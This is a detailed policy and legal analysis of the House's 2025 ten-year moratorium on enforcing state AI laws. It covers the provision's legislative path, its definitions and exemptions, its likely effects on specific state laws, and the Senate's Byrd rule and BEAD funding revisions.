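# The House's 2025 ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws

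## How the moratorium entered the budget bill and passed the House

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act (H.R. 1), a large tax and spending bill. Section 43201(c) of the House bill would have barred states and localities from enforcing most of their laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*, the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to strike the provision, and President Trump signed the bill without it on 4 July.

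### Preemption and budget reconciliation

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. The US Constitution ranks valid federal statutes above state ones, so Congress can override state rules in any field it has the power to regulate. Lawyers call preemption "express" when a statute states it explicitly.

A historical review by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress does not typically preempt state laws without a federal replacement, and that the major preemption laws have typically had support from both parties. These laws tend to come from a bargain in which lawmakers who want regulation get a federal rule, and companies worried about growing state requirements get a single rule to follow. The moratorium contained no such bargain because it took away state rules without supplying federal ones. The law firm DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in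 US Congress* (2025) called this kind of preemption uncommon, although Congress can legally preempt state AI laws without first passing its own.

A bill like that would have struggled in the Senate. A minority of senators can keep debate on most legislation open indefinitely (a filibuster), and ending debate takes 60 of 100 votes. Republicans held 53 seats, so they would have needed seven Democrats.

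Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, because Senate rules limit debate on the bill and so prevent a filibuster. Congress first adopts a budget resolution that directs its committees to write changes to spending, revenue or the debt limit. In the House, the Budget Committee then combines the committees' pieces into one bill. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can challenge provisions that are not really about the budget.

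The budget bill suited a proposal that could not win the seven Democratic votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Axios (2025) observed that the House bill let Republicans advance technology priorities that are "normally a heavy lift to pass on their own". It also meant that a Republican who disliked the moratorium could oppose it in the final vote only by opposing the party's tax cuts too. In December 2025, Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine that saw strong reasons to oppose state-level regulation, judged that standalone preemption would not reach 60 votes. That judgment came after the Senate's 99 to 1 vote, so it is weaker evidence about support in May, but nothing suggests that the votes were there earlier.

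### State AI laws in spring 2025

On 9 May 2025, *1,000 AI Bills*, by Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, reported that lawmakers had introduced a thousand AI bills in just over four months, or almost eight a day. The vast majority were state bills, though the figure includes bills in Congress. Frazier is a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, and Thierer works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025) reported nearly 700 state bills in all of 2024.

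Most bills die, and these counts lump together very different ones. Frazier and Thierer themselves praised the bills that would study government use of AI or promote it, along with a Montana law, enacted in April, that protects the public's access to computing. So "a thousand bills" overstates how much regulation was coming, though it does convey how many legislatures had taken up the subject.

The broadest enacted law at stake was Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024 and then due to take effect on 1 February 2026. It covered developers and users of "high-risk" systems, those that make or substantially influence consequential decisions about people in areas such as hiring, lending, housing and health care. A main aim was to prevent discrimination. Deepfake laws were far more common. Brookings found that more than half of the states had legislated on digital replicas and other deepfakes,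 particularly nonconsensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material, and at least 16 states had passed bills in 2024 on AI in elections.

Other laws dealt with transparency. Utah required certain disclosures about the use of AI. A 2021 New York City law required that AI tools for screening job applicants be audited and that applicants be notified of their use. A California law due to take effect in 2026 would require developers of generative AI to post documentation of their training data online. Government Technology singled out the California law as one the moratorium would make unenforceable.

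Governors had also stopped some of the more ambitious bills. Virginia's Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed one on algorithmic discrimination. California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed one on the most advanced models, although he signed 18 narrower AI laws the same year.

### From the "learning period" to Senator Cruz's question

The idea of a pause dates from the month Colorado's governor signed the AI Act. In May 2024, the R Street Institute published Thierer's *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*, which cited the Colorado law and a pending California bill as signs of where regulation was heading and asked Congress for a moratorium. The "learning period" would block any new general-purpose AI regulator, new licensing schemes and open-ended liability for algorithms. It would also preempt state and local rules that impeded a national market.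 Policymakers would use the time to find out which problems needed new rules.

Thierer's proposal differed from the one the House passed a year later in that it restrained the federal government as well as the states and did not specify a number of years. Thierer also wanted exceptions for areas that states have traditionally run, including education, insurance and law enforcement, and conceded that some sectors would have to stay with state and local governments "for better or worse". Existing laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection, would still apply to AI.

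In testimony to the Joint Economic Committee in June 2024, Thierer (2024) again recommended a learning period moratorium, as part of a wider AI agenda. On 3 April 2025, Thierer (2025) submitted the proposal directly to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which later wrote the House provision. *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, filed with the committee's data privacy working group, addressed the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, by name.

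By then the moratorium had become something of a fallback. In their article of 9 May, Frazier and Thierer presented Congress with two options. It could set a uniform national standard and expressly preempt state rules that conflicted with it, or, if that proved too difficult in the short term, it could pause new AI regulation for a time. They were explicit that the pause would leave earlier laws in force. (They use "express preemption" for the first option only. In the ordinary legal sense a moratorium on state enforcement is express preemption too, since the statute tells the states outright what they may not do.)

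The day before that article appeared, the idea had surfaced in the Senate. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing on AI competitiveness with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Cruz opened by praising what he called a 10-year internet tax moratorium from 1998. According to *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025), the last question of the hearing was whether the executives would support "a 10 year learning period" on comprehensive state AI regulation, "or some form of federal preemption".

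In their answers, all four favored federal leadership, but none clearly asked for ten years without state enforcement. Altman was "not sure what a 10 year learning period means" but liked the sound of a single, light-touch federal approach. Su wanted an aligned federal approach "with really thoughtful regulation", and Intrator agreed with both. Smith came closest to endorsing a pause when he spoke of giving the country time, but he also said that many details remained to be worked out, and he wanted the federal government to lead on product safety and pre-release reviews.

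Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy, pointed out that Cruz's phrase resembled the R Street proposal. Hendrix (2025), in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*, used that observation to trace the idea back to Thierer. The shared vocabulary and the April filing make this history plausible, but they do not establish who drafted the House provision. The provision also differed from Thierer's plan in important ways, since it bound only the states and applied to existing laws.

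### From the committee text to House passage

Guthrie released the text on Sunday 11 May, three days after Cruz's hearing. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025) is a nine-page draft of Subtitle C, the bill's communications portion. The first four pages cover radio spectrum auctions. The rest is section 43201, which gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal information technology with commercial AI and, in subsection (c), imposed the moratorium. The IAPP, citing Politico, reported that Guthrie, the committee's chairman, described the moratorium as a guardrail protecting the $500 million project from state AI laws.

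The committee took up the text two days later at a markup, the session in which a committee debates a bill, votes on amendments and decides whether to send it on. The markup ran from 2 p.m. on Tuesday 13 May to 4:17 p.m. on Wednesday, and most amendments concerned the health portion. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, offered the amendment to strike the moratorium, which he called an "unprecedented giveaway to Big Tech", according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had co-chaired the House's AI task force, spoke against the amendment but did not defend the full term. "No one wants this to go on for ten years," he said, in Hendrix's account, adding that Congress needed to write a national framework. The amendment failed, 24 to 29.

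The committee then voted 29 to 24 to advance the text. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025) shows that this vote sent all of Subtitle C, including spectrum auctions, to the Budget Committee without amendment. The IAPP described it as a vote to advance the moratorium, which was only one part of the subtitle. The committee voted separately on the energy and environment portions, which passed by the same 29 to 24, so the tally probably reflects party discipline more than members' opinions of state AI laws. The vote on Pallone's amendment is a better measure of the committee's position on the moratorium, and it also split almost exactly along party lines.

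The Budget Committee voted down the budget bill on 16 May but reversed itself within days. The Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate on the House floor, met on the bill at 1 a.m. on 21 May. At that meeting Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to have the moratorium removed, but the IAPP reported that the committee defeated the attempt.

That was the last chance to remove the provision in the House. The Rules Committee approved a "closed" rule by 8 votes to 4, and the full House adopted it on 22 May by 217 to 212. According to the House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 1* (2025), the rule allowed two hours of general debate and no floor amendments, and it treated a revised text of the bill as already adopted. The full House therefore never voted separately on the moratorium or on the changes to its wording, which included an exemption for criminal penalties. Only members of two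 committees had voted on whether to remove the moratorium.

The House passed the bill on the morning of 22 May by 215 to 214, with one member voting present. The House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of May 21, 2025* (2025) lists the vote under the previous day because that legislative day had not ended. All 215 votes in favor came from Republicans. Two Republicans, Warren Davidson of Ohio and Thomas Massie of Kentucky, joined 212 Democrats in voting no, and both cited the deficit, according to the Washington Examiner's *The five House Republicans who didn’t vote for Trump’s ‘big, beautiful bill’* (2025).

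At least one member who voted yes later said she had not known about the moratorium. On 3 June Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, wrote on X, "I did not know about this section on pages 278-279". In the same post, which the Washington Examiner reproduced, she called the provision a violation of states' rights and said she would have voted no. She repeated the point two days later while presiding over a House hearing on AI, where MeriTalk reported her saying, "I thought I was voting on taxes, energy, and border security."

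In Latin Times' *Marjorie Taylor Greene Admits She Didn't Read Trump Spending Bill*, Greene explained that members get the full text only very close to the vote. That is fair for the final wording, which came out of the Rules Committee a day before passage. But the moratorium itself had been public since 11 May, and the press had covered the committee fight over it. Mike Flood, a Nebraska Republican, made a similar admission at a town hall, but The Daily Beast's *Town Hall Erupts at GOP Rep's Confession About Trump's 'Beautiful' Bill* shows that he was talking about a different provision, on defying court orders.

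The bill passed by 215 to 214, so one switch from yes to no would have defeated it. The moratorium might still have survived if Greene had noticed it and objected before the vote, because two Republicans were absent and party leaders could have looked for another vote. They could also have dropped the clause. Greene promised to vote against the bill if it came back from the Senate with the moratorium still in it, and Republican leaders had very few votes to spare. The moratorium was gone when the House voted again on 3 July, so she didn't have to act on that promise, and the bill passed by 218 to 214.

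## What the text banned, defined and exempted

### The ban on enforcement

The U.S. House's version of the *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* set a ten-year moratorium starting on the date of enactment. During that period, no state or "political subdivision" of a state, such as a city or county, could enforce its laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The ban applied only to systems "entered into interstate commerce".

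States could still have passed AI laws under the moratorium. Some descriptions were wrong about this, including the IAPP's, which called the provision a ban on "enacting and enforcing" AI regulations. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and an opponent of the moratorium, drew the distinction in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (2025) but thought states unlikely to adopt laws they could not enforce. The moratorium would not have repealed existing laws, and states could have enforced them again after ten years. The text did not make clear whether a state could then take action against a company for its conduct during the moratorium.

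The House Energy and Commerce Committee's earlier text was broader. It would have barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" the same three technologies. Read literally, this could have covered federal AI laws too, so the House-passed text limited the ban to the laws of the state and its localities. It also added the phrase about interstate commerce and an exemption for criminal penalties.

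A committee spokesperson told the IAPP that the changes followed consultation with consumer protection groups. The spokesperson said the changes were important for enforcing laws on child sexual abuse material and for preserving criminal penalties for abuses of AI. This explains the criminal exemption but not the rest of the new wording.

The other changes to the text may have had little effect. In *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech* (2025), David Brody, a civil rights lawyer, argued that "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" means the same as "regulating", because the last two words cover every other kind of regulation. A court might instead read those words in light of "limiting" and "restricting", and exclude laws that only encourage AI from the ban. Brody also thought the interstate commerce phrase excluded very little. It reflects a constitutional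 limit on what Congress can regulate, but the Supreme Court interprets interstate commerce broadly, and most digital products cross state lines.

### What counted as AI

The bill took its definition of AI from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 (15 U.S.C. 9401), which Haykel (2025) quotes in full in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*. It defines AI as a machine-based system that works toward objectives people have set, by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment. Such systems use machine and human inputs to perceive environments, turn those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and use the models to form options for information or action.

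The bill then defined the three things it covered:

- An AI model is a software component of an information system that implements AI. It turns a defined set of inputs into outputs by computational, statistical or machine-learning methods.
- An AI system is any "data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that operates wholly or partly using AI. The committee text had also listed software and applications. Dropping them probably made little difference, since most software is a tool of some kind.
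- An automated decision system is a computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI. It must issue a "simplified output" that materially influences a human decision or replaces it. The bill gave scores, classifications and recommendations as examples of such outputs.

The definition of an automated decision system is the broadest, because it does not require AI. Suppose, for example, that a tenant-screening company studies 10,000 past tenancies and finds that evictions and late payments predict missed rent. It writes a formula that starts at 100 points and subtracts 25 for each past eviction and 5 for each late payment. An applicant with one eviction and three late payments scores 60, and a landlord who wants at least 70 rejects the applicant.

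The formula is an automated decision system because it is a computational process derived from statistical modeling, and its output, a score, influenced the landlord's decision. It qualifies even though it uses no machine learning and a spreadsheet could do the arithmetic. A state law requiring the company to show applicants their scores and correct mistakes would regulate that system, so the state would need an exemption to enforce it. Many credit scores work in a similar way. In *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025), a collection of comments, Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy named credit scoring among the areas where state laws were at risk.

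The definition covers much more than most people would call AI. Haykel, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, thought it might cover the algorithms that select posts for social media feeds, and so put at risk a 2024 New York law on addictive feeds for children. Brody went further and concluded that the definition amounts to "any meaningful use of a computer", which seems too strong. That reading gives the word "simplified" almost no effect, and courts usually try to give every word in a statute some effect. It would also include word processors, which don't issue anything much like a score.

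Some supporters of the moratorium agreed that the definitions were broad. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Hendrix that they arguably covered advanced spreadsheets and databases. Chilson had objected to similar definitions in state laws, where they leave businesses unsure whether they must comply, but he was less worried about them here. In his view, a court would only have to decide whether a state law singled out AI, which is usually easy to tell. This reasoning holds only if the moratorium spared laws that don't single out AI.

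### The exemptions

The rule of construction listed the laws that states could still enforce. A state law qualified if it met all three of these conditions:

- Promotion: its "primary purpose and effect" is to remove legal impediments to AI, to facilitate its deployment or operation, or to streamline procedures such as licensing, zoning and procurement in a way that helps people adopt it.
- Equal treatment: it imposes no substantive requirement on covered systems, such as rules on design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability or taxes. There are two exceptions. The requirement may come from federal law, or it may come from a "generally applicable law" that treats other systems with "comparable functions" in the same manner.
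- Fees: it imposes no fee or bond, unless the charge is reasonable, based on cost, and the same for comparable systems that are not AI.

Separately, states could enforce any provision "to the extent that" violating it carried a criminal penalty. In logical form:

Exempt = (promotion AND equal treatment AND fees) OR criminal penalty

An ordinary state law that lets the attorney general sue businesses for deceiving customers isn't exempt, even though the words "generally applicable" seem meant to protect such laws. It meets the fee condition because it charges no fee, and it should meet the equal treatment condition because it imposes civil liability on every business in the same way. But it fails the promotion condition because its purpose isn't to help AI spread.

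Reading "and" as "or" doesn't fix this. As Brody pointed out, a law could then qualify just by charging no fee, whatever design rules it imposed on AI. A sensible version, which the drafters may well have meant but didn't write, would exempt laws that promote AI and also laws that meet both of the other conditions.

Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) suspected that the "and" was not a mistake. He told Hendrix that the House had revised much of the provision and left the word in place. The changes to the committee text give this some support. The committee had joined four conditions with "and", so a law's primary purpose had to be both removing legal impediments and streamlining procedures. The House-passed text merged those two conditions with an "or", so somebody had looked at how the list fitted together. But the new version is also ungrammatical, exempting any law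 "that" "the primary purpose and effect of which is to" help AI, which looks more like haste than careful design.

An update to *The AI Moratorium Could Gut State Tax Revenues* (Brody, 2025) reported that Senator Cruz's office had released a Senate version on 25 June with "or" between its two exception clauses. Brody thought this appeared to let states enforce generally applicable laws. The change can't show what the House meant in May, but it suggests that the lack of an "or" in the House text mattered.

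### Whether ordinary laws survived

Some supporters of the House bill said it exempted generally applicable law. Gabriel Weil, who teaches tort law at Touro University, found no support for this claim in either the committee text or the House-passed text (*The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, 2025).

Others read the same words the opposite way. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, wrote that states could keep enforcing technology-neutral laws, including most of their privacy and cybersecurity statutes. Zweifel-Keegan, in *Policy analysis*, similarly wrote that the committee text appeared designed to spare laws that treat a harm the same whether or not AI caused it. Both readings treat the equal treatment condition as an exemption in its own right and do not account for the "and". They are plausible accounts of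 what the drafters wanted. Representative Obernolte also said at a hearing the day before the House vote that states would be free to apply consumer protection laws that did not target AI. Venzke answered that courts would follow the plain meaning of the text over what its supporters said in committee.

Supporters have a better argument that doesn't depend on the exemptions. The moratorium covers only laws "regulating" AI, and the bill never defines that word. If a fraud law does not regulate AI merely because a swindler used a chatbot, the moratorium does not cover it and the state needs no exemption. Frazier and Thierer thought courts might adopt this reading through the presumption against preemption. Under this principle, judges assume Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". They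 added that lawyers dispute whether the presumption applies when a statute expressly preempts state law, as the moratorium does.

Venzke replied that a law can regulate something without singling it out. Speed limits regulate trucks, though they also apply to cars and scooters. The equal treatment condition also counts against the narrow reading, since Congress would hardly need to exempt general laws that the ban didn't cover. Frazier and Thierer themselves list a rule of interpretation that supports the broader reading: when a statute names some exceptions, courts may infer that there are no others.

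A court would probably have spared ordinary fraud and contract law. It is hard to believe that Congress meant to suspend those laws for ten years in a section on modernizing government computers, and the reference to generally applicable laws, though badly placed, suggests that it didn't. But businesses and states would have had to wait for the courts to confirm this. Brody guessed that the litigation would take at least five to ten years, possibly the whole length of the moratorium.

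Even without the "and", the equal treatment condition would have protected less than it seems to, because it requires a comparison with non-AI systems that do something similar. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports told Hendrix that AI is valuable largely because it does new things, and that realistic deepfakes, self-driving cars and facial recognition may have no such counterpart. The broad definitions narrow the options further. In the tenant-screening example, a rival company's formula can't serve as the comparison because it is also an automated decision system, and a landlord's own judgment can't because it isn't a "model" or "system".

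Frazier and Thierer suggested that a state worried about AI discrimination in lending should strengthen its general anti-discrimination laws for "all automated decision-making systems". But automated decision systems are one of the three things the moratorium named, so the new rules would single out a covered technology. Thierer had told Hendrix that the moratorium would rightly limit the use of rules on such systems as "backdoor AI regulation".

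### How particular state laws would have fared

The table applies the House-passed text to several kinds of state law.

| State law | Likely result | Clear or contested |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act | Not enforceable | Clear |
| Right to opt out of profiling | Probably not enforceable | Contested |
| Criminal penalties for deepfakes | Enforceable | Clear |
| Civil penalties and lawsuits over deepfakes | Uncertain | Contested |
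| Rules on state agencies' purchase of AI | Probably not enforceable for commercial products | Contested |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Uncertain | Contested |

The moratorium clearly covers Colorado's AI Act, which imposes a duty of care backed by civil liability and fits none of the exemptions. Cantwell, Haykel and Zweifel-Keegan all expected the moratorium to block the act, and Chilson, who favored the moratorium, thought that was a good thing. The same reasoning applies to California's law on disclosing training data.

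Privacy laws are harder to classify because only parts of them concern automation. Cantwell counted 17 states that let people opt out of profiling, which usually means automated processing of personal data to predict things like someone's health, finances or behavior. Zweifel-Keegan expected the moratorium to block such provisions and leave the rest of each privacy law in force, if courts could separate the two. Haykel was less sure about the Texas law, since a court might apply the ban only to laws whose main focus is AI. The argument that the moratorium would block the opt-outs seems stronger, because the Texas one applies to "solely automated processing" behind decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which is very close to the bill's definition of an automated decision system.

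The House-passed text's effect on deepfake laws depended largely on whether their penalties were criminal or civil. Virginia's 2025 law makes it a crime to use synthetic content for fraud or defamation and lets the people depicted sue for damages. Haykel concluded that the House-passed text exempted the criminal part and might void the civil part. The committee text exempted neither.

The civil part might survive in two ways. A court could decide that a deepfake law regulates what AI produces, not the AI itself, a distinction Haykel raised about a Wisconsin law on political ads. Or it could decide that when a victim sues, the victim is enforcing the law, not the state. Brody rejected this second argument, citing *New York Times v. Sullivan*, in which the Supreme Court applied constitutional limits to a private defamation suit because a state court was applying state law. But that case concerned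 the reach of the Constitution, not the meaning of "enforce" in a statute, so it doesn't settle the point. The second argument also wouldn't help a law like Arizona's, which punishes some election deepfakes with a civil penalty.

The moratorium could have stopped victims of nonconsensual sexual images from suing under state laws. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed the week of the House vote, requires social media platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. But Brookings noted that, unlike some state laws, it doesn't give victims the right to sue.

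Cantwell and Haykel disagreed about states' rules for their own agencies. A Maryland law, for instance, bars agencies from buying AI systems that don't meet its requirements. Cantwell thought the moratorium would block rules on buying and using commercial AI, but not rules on AI that a state develops itself. Haykel thought a New Hampshire law on state agencies' use of AI would probably survive, because it didn't seem to regulate AI in connection with interstate commerce. Cantwell's reading fits the wording better. In the House-passed text, "entered into interstate commerce" describes the AI system, and a product that an agency buys from an out-of-state vendor has plainly entered it. It is less clear that a state "enforces" a law when its own agencies simply follow it.

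Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects people's voices from unauthorized commercial use, including simulations. Cantwell listed it among laws that the moratorium might block because they "specifically call out AI." Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, instead describes it as a ban on copying an artist's voice by any technological means, which legislators passed because AI had made such copying much better. Haykel added that the moratorium's effect on the act might depend on whether a court looked only at the 2024 changes or at the whole Tennessee statute they amended, which protected names and likenesses more generally.

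In December 2025, months after the moratorium had failed, Bullock, of the research organization LawAI, used the act to show that the meaning of "generally applicable" was still unsettled. Experts agree only that a generally applicable law does not single out AI. They disagree about whether the term covers laws that respond to AI without mentioning it, or older laws that happen to burden AI more than other technologies. LawAI looked for court decisions on the phrase and found none that helped much in determining what it would mean for AI preemption. Bullock expected courts to disagree about the meaning if Congress ever enacted an exemption for generally applicable laws.

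## The Byrd rule objection and the Senate's answer

The Byrd rule binds only the Senate, so the House could pass the moratorium without complying with it. In the Senate, a single senator's objection could have been enough to remove the provision.

### How the Byrd rule works

The Byrd rule is section 313 of the Congressional Budget Act. Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia proposed the original version in 1985, complaining that the reconciliation bill then before the Senate contained 122 extraneous items. The Senate adopted it 96 to 0, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* (2016).

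To enforce the rule, a senator raises a "point of order" against particular words in the bill, and the presiding officer rules on it with the parliamentarian's advice. If the objection succeeds, those words are removed and the rest of the bill goes ahead. Waiving the rule or overturning the ruling takes 60 votes, the same number needed to end a filibuster, so a party that lacks the votes for an ordinary bill usually can't keep the provision either. From 1985 to 2016 the Senate sustained 60 of 70 points of order at least in part, and rejected 48 of 57 motions to waive. Many disputes end before the bill reaches the floor, because the parliamentarian hears arguments from both parties beforehand and the majority usually cuts or rewrites whatever she advises against.

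The rule has six tests, and two of them mattered here. Under the first, a provision is extraneous if it does not change federal spending or revenue. A provision can pass this test by changing the "terms and conditions" under which the government spends or collects money. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) explains that a qualifying condition must be necessary to determine how the money is distributed. One way to check is to see whether removing the condition changes projected spending. Rules on benefit eligibility typically qualify.

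Under the second test, a provision is extraneous if its budgetary effects are "merely incidental" to its other effects. In a law journal article, Gould (2024) calls this test the most important part of the rule and "somewhat cryptic". Because the test compares a provision's budgetary effects with its policy effects, even a very expensive provision can fail.

In 2015, for example, the House voted to repeal the individual mandate, which required most Americans to have health insurance or pay a tax penalty. Repealing it along with a similar mandate for employers would have saved about $147 billion over ten years. The parliamentarian advised that the repeal broke the rule because the savings were minor compared with the change in policy. The Senate then kept the mandate but cut the penalty to zero, and the parliamentarian accepted that.

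### The argument from the $500 million

Since the moratorium did not itself spend or raise any money, its best chance under the first test was to count as a term or condition of the spending beside it. The argument has four steps:

1. Section 43201 gives the Commerce Department $500 million, which changes federal spending.
2. The department would use the money to modernize its systems with commercial AI, and state AI laws could make those products more expensive or harder to get.
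3. The department therefore needs protection from state AI laws to spend the money as Congress intends.
4. The moratorium provides that protection, so it is a necessary condition of the spending.

Guthrie, the House committee's chairman, had made the central claim when he called the moratorium a guardrail for the project. The Markup (2025) wrote on 16 May that Republicans might use this argument to get past the Byrd rule. The dates gave the argument a little support, because the department could spend the money through 2035, according to Government Executive's *Reconciliation text includes $500 million for modernization and AI at Commerce* (2025), and the moratorium would have ended that year too.

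The first step is sound, and the second is plausible because a company that sells the same software to the government and to private customers might design it around the strictest state's rules. But states generally can't regulate a federal agency's own operations, so the danger to the project was indirect at most.

The third step is much weaker, because the department could have spent all $500 million with every state AI law in force, and removing the moratorium would not have changed the appropriation. The moratorium also covered software the department would never buy, such as a landlord's tenant-screening formula. A clause protecting only the products bought with this money would have been enough. Weil wrote that it "strains credulity" to call such broad preemption a necessary condition of updating one department's computers.

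### The argument from federal revenue

Supporters could also argue that the moratorium would affect the budget directly, by helping AI spread. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, put the benefit at up to $269 billion over ten years in *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025). It reached this figure by adding two estimates.

The smaller estimate, $65 billion, was for savings on federal contracts. The federal government would spend about $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade. CCIA assumed that AI makes such work 25% more productive and that uniform rules would raise its adoption by 20%. Multiplying the two gives a 5% saving, or $65 billion. The larger estimate, $204 billion, was for additional tax revenue. CCIA took a forecast that broad adoption of AI would add 0.4 percentage points to annual economic growth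 and converted it to $1.2 trillion of extra output over the decade. Federal revenue averages 17% of output, which gives $204 billion.

The tax estimate attributes all the growth expected from AI to preemption, which assumes that businesses would hardly adopt AI without it. If preemption accounted for a tenth of that growth, the same method would give about $20 billion. CCIA also wrote about preempting rules that discriminate against AI, while the House-passed text arguably covered many general laws too. Even the full $269 billion would not have settled whether the moratorium complied with the Byrd rule, since in 2015 the parliamentarian had found $147 billion in savings merely incidental.

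The official budget estimates did little to help the moratorium's supporters. In an 11 May email included in *E&C Reconciliation Recommendations* (2025), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the first three subtitles of the committee's text would together reduce the deficit by at least $197 billion over ten years. Those subtitles also covered energy, the environment and spectrum auctions, and the office gave no separate figure for section 43201 or for the moratorium within it. The lack of a figure did not by itself disqualify the moratorium. Under a 1993 precedent, a provision can pass the first test if the office affirms that it would change spending or revenue but can't estimate by how much.

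### The 2021 precedents

Weil accepted that state AI laws might have a distant effect on the federal budget, perhaps through the cost of AI products that agencies buy, but argued that any such effect was merely incidental. Weil's main evidence was the parliamentarian's advice on two proposals in 2021, when Democrats controlled the Senate.

One proposal would have raised the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a nearly identical bill would add $76.9 billion to deficits over ten years and directly affect the pay of 17 million workers. The parliamentarian still advised that the proposal's budgetary effects were merely incidental to a broad change in labor policy. The other proposal would have given legal status or work permits to certain undocumented immigrants. She called it a "tremendous and enduring policy change" that outweighed its effects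 on the budget. Democrats accepted her advice both times.

Both proposals would have affected federal money much more directly than the moratorium, and both failed. Their failure is strong evidence against the moratorium, although the parliamentarian judges each provision separately. A supporter could reply that the moratorium came with an appropriation and the minimum wage proposal didn't, but that matters only if the appropriation depended on the moratorium.

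According to Weil, the presiding officer could have disregarded the parliamentarian's advice, and a simple majority could then have set aside any appeal. But John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was unlikely to overrule her for AI preemption. He had already refused to do so for the party's border and tax plans, saying that it would be "totally akin to killing the filibuster".

### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

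Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee released its own text on 5 June. The text moved the provision into the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which gives states grants to extend high-speed internet service. The program had $42.45 billion, and the Senate version added $500 million that states could use for AI infrastructure. Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025) reported that the text replaced the ban with a requirement that states pause AI regulation to get a share of the new money.

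The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, read the same text differently. It found that the text mentioned broadband money only in passing and that the ban would still have bound every state, including those that turned the money down. The text also dropped the House's exemption for criminal laws. The think tank reported that Cruz tied the ban more closely to the money after the parliamentarian raised concerns, which suggests the first draft had not made the condition clear enough.

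By 23 June the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, had advised that the Senate version complied with the Byrd rule. Inside Global Tech, the law firm Covington's blog, called this "a surprise move". The Center for American Progress had predicted that even a condition on BEAD money would probably fail the rule because its budgetary effects would be merely incidental to its policy effects.

The new mechanism makes the first test much easier to pass. The House-passed text gave the $500 million to a federal department whatever the states did, while in the Senate version a state's AI policy determined whether it could receive the money. California, for example, could keep enforcing its AI laws if it gave up its share. The condition therefore worked like an eligibility rule for a benefit, and removing it could change where the money went.

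It is harder to explain how the Senate version passed the second test, since $500 million is still small next to a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. MacDonough's reasons are not public. She may have reasoned as in 2015, when the parliamentarian rejected repeal of the insurance mandate as a direct change in policy but accepted cutting the penalty to zero, which changed only the money attached to it. The Senate version also relied on money, at least formally.

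The parliamentarian's advice did not cover the House-passed text, which the Senate had replaced before anyone could raise a point of order against it. She did review the whole House bill before it went to the Senate, but the Congressional Research Service describes that review as a search for anything that could make the entire bill lose its protection from a filibuster, not a decision on whether each provision complies with the Byrd rule. Inside Global Tech said the House's ban would probably have broken the rule. That seems right, but the Senate never decided the point.

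Some supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws disliked the new mechanism. ICLE, a research center that applies economics to law, favored a pause but objected to joining two unrelated policies in *Commerce Committee Should Be Wary of Tying State AI-Law Moratorium to BEAD*. It conceded that joining them might be the "least-harmful option, given procedural constraints".

### How much broadband money was at risk

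Cruz said the condition was voluntary and applied only to the new $500 million. Cantwell replied in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the Senate version used new money worth 1.2% of the program to put all $42.45 billion at risk. The federal government had already legally committed, or "obligated", the original money to the states, but no state had received its full award.

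Bullock and Arnold (2025) agreed with Cruz in *The AI Moratorium* that one subsection applied only to new money. They found the problem in another clause, which let the Commerce Department take back "grant funds" from a state that broke the condition, without limiting this to the new funds. A state with a $1 billion award that accepted another $10 million and then enforced a law on hiring algorithms could lose the whole $1.01 billion.

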